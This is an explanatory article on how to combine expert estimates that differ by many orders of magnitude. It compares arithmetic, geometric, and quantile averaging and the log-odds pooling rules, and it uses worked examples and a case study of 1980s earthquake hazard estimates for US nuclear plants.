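# Combining expert estimates that disagree by many orders of magnitude

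## What it means for estimates to differ by orders of magnitude

Combining expert estimates means turning several specialists' answers to one question into a single usable answer. When the answers are close together, an ordinary average usually works. The task is harder when they differ by factors of thousands, billions or far more. Experts have disagreed this much about the earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants, the energy of empty space, the number of civilizations in the galaxy and the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. In such cases, two reasonable ways of averaging the same answers can give results that differ by a factor of thousands.

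### Scales, point estimates and distributions

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The numbers 300 and 300,000 are three orders of magnitude apart, because the larger is 10 × 10 × 10 times the smaller. Numbers this far apart are hard to show on an ordinary scale, where equal distances represent equal differences. On a ruler with one centimetre per unit, the mark for ten million would be 100 kilometres from zero. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. If each factor of ten takes up one centimetre, 1 and ten million are seven centimetres apart. A number's distance from 1 in centimetres is then its logarithm, the power to which ten must be raised to get that number. The logarithm of 1,000, for example, is 3. Zero has no position on a logarithmic scale, which matters when an expert estimates that a risk is zero.

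Many published estimates are point estimates, single numbers with no statement of uncertainty. A probability distribution gives a probability to every range of possible values. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many such exercises, shows how an interviewer can get a distribution from an expert. In his example, a colleague estimates how long it takes to drive to the airport. The colleague first gives 45 minutes as the longest it could take, then remembers a 60-minute trip that ended in a missed flight, and settles on 65. Further questions produce a minimum of 25 to 30 minutes, a 98% chance of arriving within an hour and a 65% chance of needing more than 40 minutes. Each answer gives a point on the colleague's probability distribution. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who begin with one figure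 tend to adjust too little away from it.

The colleague's first maximum was too low, which is typical. Morgan summarizes 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, in which the true answer fell outside people's stated ranges more often than the 2% of the time it should have. For over two decades, physicists' error ranges for the recommended value of the speed of light also did not include the value accepted today. So when two experts' ranges don't overlap, part of the gap may exist because both experts made their ranges too narrow.

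### Three averages

Suppose three experts estimate the same quantity at 10, 1,000 and 10 million. The arithmetic mean, their sum divided by three, is about 3.3 million. The median, the middle value, is 1,000. The geometric mean is 10 raised to the average of the estimates' base-10 logarithms. Those logarithms are 1, 3 and 7, which average 3.67, so the geometric mean is about 4,600. The arithmetic mean is more than 3,000 times the median.

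The arithmetic mean, geometric mean and median also respond differently when one expert revises an estimate. If the highest estimate rises from 10 million to 100 million, the arithmetic mean rises tenfold, to about 33 million, while the geometric mean roughly doubles, to 10,000, and the median does not change. If instead the lowest estimate falls from 10 to 0.01, the geometric mean drops to about 460, while the arithmetic mean falls by only about 3 from 3.3 million. With estimates this far apart, the arithmetic mean is in effect the highest estimate divided by the number of experts. The geometric mean gives a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease the same influence, but a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

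The right average depends on what it will be used for. A government that wants to know the average loss over many similar accidents needs the arithmetic mean, because a rare accident that kills a million people adds a million deaths to the total. Someone who wants a figure that the true value is equally likely to be above or below needs the median.

### The lognormal distribution

The same difference between averages appears within a single expert's uncertainty. The usual way to describe uncertainty that spans several factors of ten is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution tends to arise when a quantity is the product of many independent positive factors, because the quantity's logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve.

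On the logarithmic scale the curve is symmetrical, so the median and the geometric mean are both at its centre. The arithmetic mean is higher. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be 100 times more or 100 times less than 1,000, it is either 100,000 or 10, and the arithmetic mean is about 50,000. This happens because the low value must be less than 1,000 below the centre, while the high value can be any distance above it.

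For a lognormal distribution, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A standard deviation of s orders of magnitude corresponds to σ = 2.303 × s, so the ratio of mean to median is 10^(1.151 × s²), which grows very fast as s increases.

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Mean as a multiple of the median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
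|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 28% |
| 1 | 14 | 12% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 23 billion | 0.03% |

A standard deviation of two orders of magnitude means that the expert sees about a two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of 100 of the median, in either direction. This range is wide but not absurd, yet it puts the mean at about 40,000 times the median. The expert is also 99% confident that the true value is below the mean.

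Nearly all of such a mean comes from the far upper end of the curve. Half of it comes from values more than nine orders of magnitude above the median, which together have a probability of about two in a million. A computer simulation that draws 10,000 values will usually miss them all and give a mean that is much too low. The mean is also sensitive to any ceiling on the quantity. If the value cannot physically be more than a million times the median, cutting the curve off there removes only about one part in 740 of the probability but lowers the mean from 40,000 times the median to about 2,200 times. An expert who chose the lognormal shape for convenience has probably given no thought to that part of the curve.

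### Why experts end up so far apart

Wide disagreement has at least four possible causes. The experts may be answering different questions, multiplying many uncertain factors, or relying on different models of how the world works, or one of them may have made an error. These causes have different remedies, but the estimates alone do not show which causes apply.

Experts can give very different estimates because they interpret the same question differently. One epidemiologist who forecasts the deaths from a new disease may count confirmed deaths in one country by the end of the year, and another may count every death worldwide until the disease disappears. Both could be right, and an average of their figures would answer neither question. In the talk *Risk and expert judgment*, Burgman (2026) advises experts to discuss a question's wording before they answer, to remove this kind of ambiguity.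 Words for probability are especially ambiguous. Morgan describes how members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers to terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied across four orders of magnitude, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied across more than five. The two terms overlapped, so one member's "likely" could be a smaller probability than another's "not likely". Such words can also conceal disagreement, because experts who would give very different numbers may all sign a sentence that says "likely".

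Experts who disagree only mildly about each factor in a calculation can reach very different answers when they multiply many factors together. Suppose two experts each multiply eight factors, and their values for every factor differ by a factor of five. If one expert is higher at every step, as a consistent optimist might be compared with a consistent pessimist, their final answers differ by 5 to the eighth power, or about 390,000. If the differences fall in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical gap is nearer to a factor of 100. It then helps to find the factors that contribute most to the spread. Morgan and his colleagues have experts sort cards, each naming one factor, first by how strongly it influences the result and then by how much it adds to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ because a factor with a strong influence may be well measured.

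Experts who agree on every measurement can still give very different estimates if they use different models. If a chemical gives cancer to 10% of laboratory animals at a high dose, the risk at a thousandth of that dose depends on how risk changes with dose. It is 1 in 10,000 if risk is proportional to dose, 1 in 10 million if risk is proportional to the square of the dose, and possibly zero if the body repairs all damage below some threshold. Better data at the high dose would not reconcile these estimates, because the disagreement is about low doses, where nobody has data. Morgan describes 1994 work by John Evans and colleagues on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. They built probability trees, branching diagrams on which health experts estimated the probability that each competing account of the underlying biology was correct. The spread in the final risk followed from the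 probabilities the experts gave these assumptions.

The remaining source of disagreement is plain error. An expert who confuses grams with kilograms is wrong by three orders of magnitude, and averaging the estimates doesn't correct the mistake. Errors and real differences of judgment look alike to an outsider, so the way to tell them apart is to ask the expert. Morgan likes to bring a junior colleague to the interview who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a research group's work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often, Morgan finds, the expert knows the work and distrusts it, for instance because they doubt how the group calibrated its instrument.

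An extreme estimate is not in itself evidence of error. In a 2009 report on scientific uncertainty, with Morgan as lead author, the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) warned that the outlier may be the only expert who has the physics right. A rule that drops the highest and lowest estimates before averaging would discard that expert's estimate.

### Whether to combine at all

The case for a single answer is practical. A town builds a sea wall to one height and an insurer charges one premium. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, stated the requirement formally: a decision maker who consults several experts, and who wants to use their views in a Bayesian analysis, must somehow form one distribution out of theirs. (A Bayesian analysis starts from a probability distribution that represents what someone believes and revises it as evidence arrives.)

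Others have objected that the honest course is to report very different views side by side. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith 1996), a short essay in *Climatic Change*, takes up the issue. The CCSP report, which Keith co-authored, cites the essay to support its advice to work out what follows from each expert's view separately and show decision makers whether the differences matter. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan 2014) also discusses when combination makes sense, and in his talk Morgan says he generally thinks it better to display the range. He argues that if the experts rely on very different models, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment." For example, the three estimates of 10, 1,000 and 10 million have a geometric mean of 4,600, which no expert proposed and no model need support.

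The organizer of an expert panel picks people to cover every serious school of thought, whereas an opinion poll samples a population at random. The number of panellists who hold a view therefore depends on the organizer's choices and doesn't measure the chance that the view is correct, although an equal-weight average treats it as if it did. Averaging can also hide which groups disagree. When the economist William Nordhaus asked experts in 1994 about the damage that climate change would do, social scientists' answers differed systematically from those of natural scientists.

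Morgan also warns against feeding combined distributions into a non-linear model, one whose output does not change in proportion to its input. Suppose one expert expects a flood of one metre, another expects three metres, and the town's wall is 2.5 metres high. The average flood of two metres would do no damage, although one expert expects a disaster. A method that averages the experts' probabilities instead of their flood heights still gives the disaster some probability, so the warning applies less strongly to it. But even that method causes problems if the model has several inputs and the analyst pools each one separately. Suppose one expert puts two factors at 10 each and the other puts them at 1,000 each. Their products are 100 and one million, but pooling the factors separately also pairs 10 with 1,000, a combination neither expert believes in.

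How much the objection matters depends on how much the experts' distributions overlap. CCSP found that the choice of method makes little difference when the overlap is substantial. When the distributions barely overlap, CCSP often advises running the analysis once for each school of thought instead of combining them. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* (2016) makes the same recommendation in a study of river restoration, where differences between experts' judgments ranged from slight to considerable.

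Separate analyses are enough when they all support the same action. Suppose a flood would cost a town $100 million, and two experts put its probability at 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000. The expected loss, probability times cost, is $10 million on the first estimate and $1,000 on the second. A $500 supply of sandbags that would prevent the damage is worth buying on either estimate, but a $1 million wall is worth building only on the first. If the council wants to keep expected losses low, building the wall makes sense only if it gives the first expert at least about one chance in ten of being right. Reporting the estimates separately leaves the council to choose that weight, even if only implicitly, when it decides whether to build.

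## How the averaging rules behave when estimates are far apart

Analysts who want a single answer usually use one of four averaging rules. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and quantile averaging combine whole probability distributions, while the geometric mean of odds combines probabilities of a yes-or-no event. The weights in each rule, w₁ for expert 1, w₂ for expert 2 and so on, add up to one. If the analyst trusts n experts equally, each weight is 1/n.

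### The four rules

The linear pool averages the probabilities that the experts give to each outcome. For a quantity that can take any value, it averages their probability densities, which are the heights of their curves at each value x:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

The result is what someone would believe if they thought exactly one expert was right and treated each expert's weight as the probability that the expert was the right one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to Stone (1961), or even to the mathematician Laplace.

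The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, after raising each to the power of its expert's weight:

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant c rescales the curve so that its total probability is one. Because the rule multiplies the experts' curves together, a value that one expert considers almost impossible can end up less likely than a value that every expert considers very unlikely.

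Quantile averaging works along the other axis of the graph. It averages the experts' 5th percentiles, then their medians, then their 95th percentiles, and so on:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

Here Qᵢ(p) is the value that expert i thinks the quantity has a probability p of falling below. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, notes that averaging quantiles is much simpler than the other methods, because experts usually give only a few percentiles and the analyst doesn't have to guess the rest of the curve. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined epidemic forecasts from many teams, adopted this method.

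The geometric mean of odds applies to a yes-or-no event. The odds o of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds and converts it back to a probability:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and p = o/(1 + o)

For an event with only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log odds. Suppose one expert puts the probability of an accident at 10% and another at 0.1%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 95, a probability of 1.04%. The linear pool gives the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, 5.05%.

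### Two experts ten orders of magnitude apart

Suppose two equally trusted experts estimate the same quantity, and each gives a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The low expert's distribution is centred at 10^10 and the high expert's at 10^20. Each expert is about 95% sure that the true value is within a factor of 100 of their own centre. On a logarithmic scale, where x is the power of ten, the two distributions are bell curves centred at 10 and 20.

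The linear pool keeps both bell curves at half their height, with one peak at 10^10, another at 10^20 and almost nothing in between. For two equally weighted experts, Cooke's formula gives the pool's variance (the square of the standard deviation) as the average of their variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between their means. Here that is 1 + 100/4 = 26, so the standard deviation is about 5.1 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of this width comes from the disagreement between the experts rather than the uncertainty each of them stated.

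The logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of the two densities. The exponents in the two bell curves are −(x − 10)²/2 and −(x − 20)²/2, and their average is −(x − 15)²/2 − 12.5. The term containing x gives a bell curve centered on 15 with a standard deviation of one. The remaining factor, e^(−12.5), is about 4 in a million. This factor measures how much the experts' distributions overlap, and the rule removes it by multiplying the curve by about 270,000, so the experts' disagreement is not visible in the finished curve.

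Quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale gives the same curve. The experts' 5th percentiles, 8.4 and 18.4, average 13.4. Their medians average 15, and their 95th percentiles, 11.6 and 21.6, average 16.6.

Both the logarithmic pool and the quantile average therefore put 68% of the probability within a factor of ten of 10^15. Each expert gave that range a probability of about 3 in 100,000. If either expert is right, the pooled estimate is wrong by about five orders of magnitude, although its stated uncertainty is only one order of magnitude. The true value could be near 10^15 if both experts made large errors in opposite directions, but then their stated ranges were far too narrow, and a sensible pooled range would be much wider than either.

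Moving the experts further apart doesn't widen the single peak. Cooke proves that the variance of a quantile average does not depend on the distance between the experts' estimates. If the high expert's centre were 10^100, the quantile average would have its centre at 10^55, still with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The logarithmic pool of these two bell curves would have the same centre and standard deviation. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021) prove in *Combining probability distributions* that if every expert's density is log-concave, which means that its logarithm never curves upwards, the logarithmic pool is log-concave too and has only one peak. Bell curves are log-concave, so pooling them logarithmically never produces a result with two camps.

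The choice of rule also affects decisions that depend on the arithmetic mean. The mean of the linear pool is about 7 × 10^20, 50,000 times the logarithmic pool's mean of about 1.4 × 10^16.

The result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale, medians of 10^10 and 10^20 average to 5 × 10^19. The same happens at every other percentile, so the result is almost exactly the higher expert's distribution with every value halved. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer on either scale. An analyst who reports a quantile average of estimates this far apart therefore needs to state the scale.

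### When one expert is more certain than the other

The logarithmic pool and the quantile average agree in this example only because the experts' distributions are equally wide. Suppose the expert with the higher estimate is less certain and gives a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, while the other expert's remains at one.

| Rule | Peaks, if both standard deviations are 1 | Pooled standard deviation | Peaks, if they are 1 and 3 | Pooled standard deviation |
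|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10^10 and 10^20 | 5.1 | 10^10 and 10^20 | 5.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 10^15 | 1 | 10^11 | 1.3 |
| Quantile averaging, on the logarithmic scale | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 2 |

The quantile average is centred halfway between the experts, and its width is the average of theirs. The logarithmic pool is centred much closer to the more certain expert. De Carvalho and colleagues explain why for a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve. For these distributions, the pool averages the parameters in the exponent of the distribution's formula. For a bell curve, those parameters are the precision (one divided by the variance) and the precision times the mean. The low expert has a precision of 1 and the high expert 1/9, so the low expert counts nine times as much, and the pool's centre is (10 × 1 + 20 × 1/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 11.

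Weighting by precision is sensible if the experts' stated ranges accurately reflect what they know. But people's ranges are usually too narrow, and the logarithmic pool gives an expert more weight the more they understate their uncertainty. If the low expert claims a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude and the high expert claims 1, the low expert gets a hundred times as much weight. The pool is then centred at 10^10.1, with a standard deviation of 0.14 orders of magnitude. The linear pool still gives half of the probability to the high expert's distribution.

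### Updating, grouping and zeros

Supporters of each rule cite its formal properties. The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that Bayesian updating gives the same result whether it is done before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose the experts who gave 10% and 0.1% learn of a warning sign that is nine times as likely if the accident is going to happen as if it is not. Both multiply their odds by nine, which raises their probabilities to 50% and 0.9%. The geometric mean of their odds now corresponds to a probability of 8.7%. An analyst who had pooled first, to 1.04%, and then multiplied the pooled odds by nine would also get 8.7%. The results match because the weights add up to one, so multiplying each expert's odds by nine also multiplies the pooled odds by nine.

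With arithmetic averaging, the result depends on the order of updating and pooling. It is 25% if the experts update first and 32% if the analyst pools first and then updates. Dietrich and List point out that someone could exploit this by choosing when to disclose information.

The discrepancy disappears, however, if the analyst updates the experts' weights as well as their probabilities, because arithmetic averaging then agrees with Bayesian updating. The expert who thought an accident more likely also thought the warning sign more likely, so its appearance is evidence in that expert's favour. Suppose the sign has a 90% chance of appearing before an accident and a 10% chance otherwise. The first expert would have given the sign an 18% chance of appearing, and the second about 10%. If the analyst changes the weights in that proportion, to 64% and 36%, the weighted average of the updated probabilities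 is 32%, the same as if the analyst had averaged first and then updated.

Arithmetic averaging works better when the analyst groups outcomes together. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay by Alex Mennen, gives an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event a probability of 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. Pooling the three-way distributions logarithmically and rescaling gives one third each, but the answer for one event then depends on whether the analyst also asked about the others.

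The inconsistency can be severe when estimates are far apart. Suppose an analyst wants the probability that the quantity is above 10^17 from the two experts with centres at 10^10 and 10^20. The logarithmic pool of their full distributions gives 2.3%. If the analyst instead asks each expert only this yes-or-no question and takes the geometric mean of their odds, the result is 0.003%. The linear pool gives 50% either way. A theorem reported by Dietrich and List explains the difference. With three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy two conditions: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and when all the experts give the same distribution, the pooled distribution is the same too.

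Dietrich and List doubt that the first condition is always desirable, since the experts' views on related events may contain useful information. They also note that linear pooling can create correlations. If two experts each regard two quantities as independent, but one expects both to be high and the other expects both to be low, the quantities are correlated in the linear pool. Dietrich and List don't count this heavily against linear pooling, because logarithmic pools generally fail to preserve independence too.

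As with an ordinary geometric mean, a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, however many experts disagree. The logarithmic pool can fail when experts give full distributions. If the low expert rules out everything above 10^14 and the high expert rules out everything below 10^16, the product of their distributions is zero everywhere and can't be rescaled into a distribution. Dietrich and List therefore define the rule only for experts who give every possibility a nonzero probability. Tiny probabilities are still allowed, and they can have almost the same effect as zero. If the more optimistic of the two accident experts lowers the estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.001%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.05% to 5%.

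### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla argued that forecasters should use the geometric mean of odds by default. His reasons included that it agrees with Bayesian updating and that arithmetic averaging discards information from extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider puts the probability of an event at 10%, and an insider with better information puts it at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, so the tenfold difference in the insider's estimate hardly affects it. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

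Sevilla also had evidence from forecasting. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues combined the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean or the median. An "extremized" version, which multiplies the average log odds by a number greater than one to move the forecast away from 50%, did better still.

A larger test soon followed, on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, worse than the weighted arithmetic mean, so the choice of weights affected the score more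 than the choice of averaging rule.

This result may not be general, for several reasons. The geometric mean of odds usually gives a forecast further from 50% than the arithmetic mean does, which helps if the forecasters are too cautious. By one measure, the Metaculus community was underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards. On a later set of 330 recent questions, the geometric mean's lead over the arithmetic mean fell from 0.006 to 0.004, and its lead over the median was only 0.001. When Sevilla extremized both averages, using the factor that in hindsight suited each best, their Brier scores were equal, although the geometric mean of odds kept an advantage on a score that penalizes confident errors more heavily.

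The Metaculus test is also a weak guide to estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude. Its forecasts ran from 1% to 99%, so it included no disagreement as wide as 10% versus one in a million. When estimates are closer together, the choice of rule often makes little difference. In one of Sevilla's examples, four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war ranged from 0.39% to 2.21%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.1%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.84%.

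### When exactly one expert is right

Mennen replies that arithmetic averaging is correct when one expert has a sound model, the others add nothing useful, and the analyst cannot tell which expert is the sound one, and that analysts often face this situation. The probability of the event is then the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by each expert's chance of being the sound one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates this with an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". A claim has a probability of 30% if the question means the English city and 80% if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%, and the other rules give the wrong answer. The same applies to the two experts at 10^10 and 10^20 if they rely on incompatible theories, one of which is true. The linear pool's two peaks then describe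 the situation accurately. Sevilla later accepted this exception and recommended the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

Mennen goes further and claims that averaging log odds is never correct. Tammet and colleagues give counterexamples. The rule is exact if two experts have independent evidence, start from even odds and both report log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. The average then equals the sum of the log odds they should have reported, which is the correct Bayesian result. The rule is also exact if both experts report correctly on the same evidence, but they would then give the same number, so this case cannot justify using the rule to combine 10% and 0.1%.

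Comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* include a simulation in which averaging log odds usually beat arithmetic averaging. The simulated experts look at the same unfolding evidence at different random times, and those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log odds does better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence.

But extreme forecasts do not always come from better information. Another comment describes ten people who estimate the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets seem a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million, much nearer the truth. A reply uses the same numbers for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the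 sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here the arithmetic mean is better, although it is still too low. Any rule that uses only the ten numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

Sometimes the right answer is not between the estimates at all. If experts have separate evidence, the group as a whole knows more than any member. Tammet and colleagues show that two experts who start from even odds and each reach 80% on independent evidence should together reach 94%. The calculation multiplies their odds and then divides once by the odds from which they both started, to avoid counting that starting point twice. For experts who say 10% and 0.1%, the result depends heavily on the starting point:

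| Probability before either expert saw evidence | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

In the last row, the expert who says 0.1% has learned nothing that changes the odds, so the other expert's evidence determines the answer. In the second row, the roles are reversed. The geometric mean of odds is close to correct only if both experts started from about 1%. An analyst can often find out where the experts started by asking them, and when estimates are this far apart, asking helps more than choosing carefully between averages.

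### When the number feeds a decision

Another defence of arithmetic averaging is that it preserves the average of the experts' expected values, where an expected value is the average payoff weighted by probability. Suppose a fund can choose between a certain benefit of 10 units and a project that yields 500 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and the other at 0.1%, so their expected values for the project are 50 and 0.5 units, which average 25.25. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, 5.05%, also gives 25.25 units, which is more than the certain benefit. The geometric mean of odds gives about 5 units, which is less. If the lower estimate fell to one in a billion, the project's expected value would stay at about 25 units with the arithmetic mean but fall to about 0.005 with the geometric mean.

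This argument assumes that each expert has an even chance of being right. Someone who thinks the pessimist probably knows more should give the pessimist a higher weight, and a weight of 90% would bring the project's expected value down to 5.45 units. But the argument still shows that one very low estimate shouldn't cancel a large potential benefit unless there is a reason to trust that estimate.

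The arithmetic mean of probabilities does not suit every decision. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and a donor wants to know how long it will last. The experts' expected lifespans are 10 years and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. Applying the linear pool to their distributions for the lifespan gives the same result. Averaging the yearly probabilities first gives 5.05% and a lifespan of about 20 years, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 96 years. The safest procedure is to calculate the quantity that matters from each expert's estimate and average only at the end.

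Tammet and colleagues prove that the arithmetic mean of two probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds are always on the same side of 50%, so someone who acts only when an event is more likely than not will do the same under either rule. But if two experts put a risk at 0.1% and 10%, a regulator who orders repairs whenever the risk is above 2% would order them under the arithmetic mean (5.05%) and not under the geometric mean of odds (1.04%).

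### Evidence from questions with known answers

Researchers have also compared the rules on expert judgments whose true answers are now known, and the results depend on the criteria used. *A Meta-Data Informed Expert Judgment Aggregation and Calibration Technique* (Feldman, 2016) used 1,788 records to compare nine methods, including the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median. The criteria included accuracy, the width and reliability of the resulting ranges, and sensitivity to outliers. No method was best on every criterion, for either physical quantities or probabilities.

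Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, favour quantile averaging. They prove that it has the same mean as the linear pool but a smaller variance. It also outperformed the linear pool on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, whether the linear pool's range was too narrow or too wide.

Cooke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. For each study, Cooke tested whether the true answers fell within the pooled distributions as often as they should, with about 5% of them below the 5th percentile, for example. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed in 28 studies and the equal-weight linear pool failed in 2, about as many as chance would produce. Performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who do well on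 the test questions, failed in 3. At the stricter 0.1% level, the quantile average failed in 15 studies, and the linear pool and performance weighting failed in 1 each.

The two findings probably differ in large part because of how far apart the experts were. Forecasts of next year's inflation usually overlap, and a linear pool of overlapping forecasts can be wider than it needs to be. Cooke's formulas show that the quantile average becomes much narrower than the linear pool when the experts' distributions barely overlap. Cooke also suggests that adding experts can make quantile averages less reliable, because it raises the chance that one expert gives a very narrow range, which narrows the pooled range too. Cooke considers quantile averaging suitable for interpolation, such as estimating a distribution for 2035 from distributions for 2030 and 2040, but not for combining experts who disagree.

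The linear pool is reliable, but it scored only 0.49 on average on Cooke's measure of how much a distribution narrows down the answer, against 1.03 for the quantile average. When the two experts' estimates are 10^10 and 10^20, its central 90% range runs from about 10^8.7 to 10^21.3. Most of that range lies between the two estimates, where neither expert thinks the answer is likely to be, so reporting the range without the two peaks would leave out most of what the experts know.

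## Earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two groups of specialists used similar data to estimate how often strong earthquake shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their mean estimates for the same plant could differ by orders of magnitude. The attempt to explain the gap led to a formal procedure in which experts weight competing assumptions instead of defending their own.

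### The two studies

The studies began after the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre in California, to estimate the hazard at all 69 sites with operating plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, covered most of the same sites. Both published their main results in 1989.

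Each study needed experts for two tasks. The first was to estimate where earthquakes could start, how often they would occur and how large they could be. Livermore questioned 11 seismologists and geologists individually, while EPRI organized its geoscientists into six teams. The second was to choose ground-motion models, which are formulas that predict the shaking at a site from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Livermore asked five experts to weight a set of these models. At EPRI, a small group of analysts held workshops, then chose three models and weighted them.

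### What a hazard curve is

A hazard curve gives the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength, for a range of strengths. The usual measure of strength is peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. At a uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, for example, EPRI's method gave a median annual probability of 1 in 1,000 for shaking above 0.21 g and 1 in 5,000 for shaking above 0.40 g.

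To calculate the curve, an analyst divides the surrounding region into sources, such as faults or zones where earthquakes can start anywhere. Each source i has a yearly rate νᵢ of earthquakes large enough to matter. The analyst then works out the fraction of those earthquakes that would shake the site more strongly than a. This fraction is an average over every possible magnitude and distance, and the ground-motion model supplies the probability of exceeding a in each case. The yearly rate of shaking above a is the sum over all sources:

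λ(a) = ν₁ × fraction₁(a) + ν₂ × fraction₂(a) + …

The probability of at least one such event in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the annual rate. If λ is 1 in 5,000, the probability over 40 years is about 0.8%.

Each combination of sources, rates and ground-motion model produces its own curve, so a study with many experts produces many curves. At each level of shaking, the analyst can report their median, their 15th and 85th percentiles, or their arithmetic mean. The mean is a linear pool because it averages the probabilities.

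### Why the means were so far apart

The two studies ranked the sites by hazard in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, compared the curves for three widely separated sites. Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of them. Livermore's curves were also much more spread out, and its means exceeded EPRI's by larger factors than its medians did.

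Both the higher values and the wider spread raised Livermore's mean. If the curves' values at a given level of shaking follow a lognormal distribution, a study with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude has a mean about seven times that of a study with the same median and a standard deviation of half an order.

A single expert can have the same effect. Suppose four experts' models put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth expert's model puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. The median is still 1 in 100,000.

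Livermore had such an expert, whom the reports call only "expert 5". This expert's ground-motion model gave much higher hazards than the other four experts' models, and analysts began to publish Livermore's results both with and without it. The Paducah figures come from Risk Engineering, Inc.'s *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky* (1991), which also combined the two studies with equal weights:

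| Shaking on rock with a median yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 | EPRI | Livermore, without expert 5 | Livermore, with expert 5 | Both studies, without expert 5 | Both studies, with expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration (g) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Speed of slow shaking, one cycle per second (cm/s) | 6.6 | 14 | 21 | 8.3 | 8.5 |

Expert 5 raised Livermore's median for peak acceleration by about a quarter and its median for slow shaking by half. In the combined results, expert 5 had only a tenth of the weight, and the medians hardly changed.

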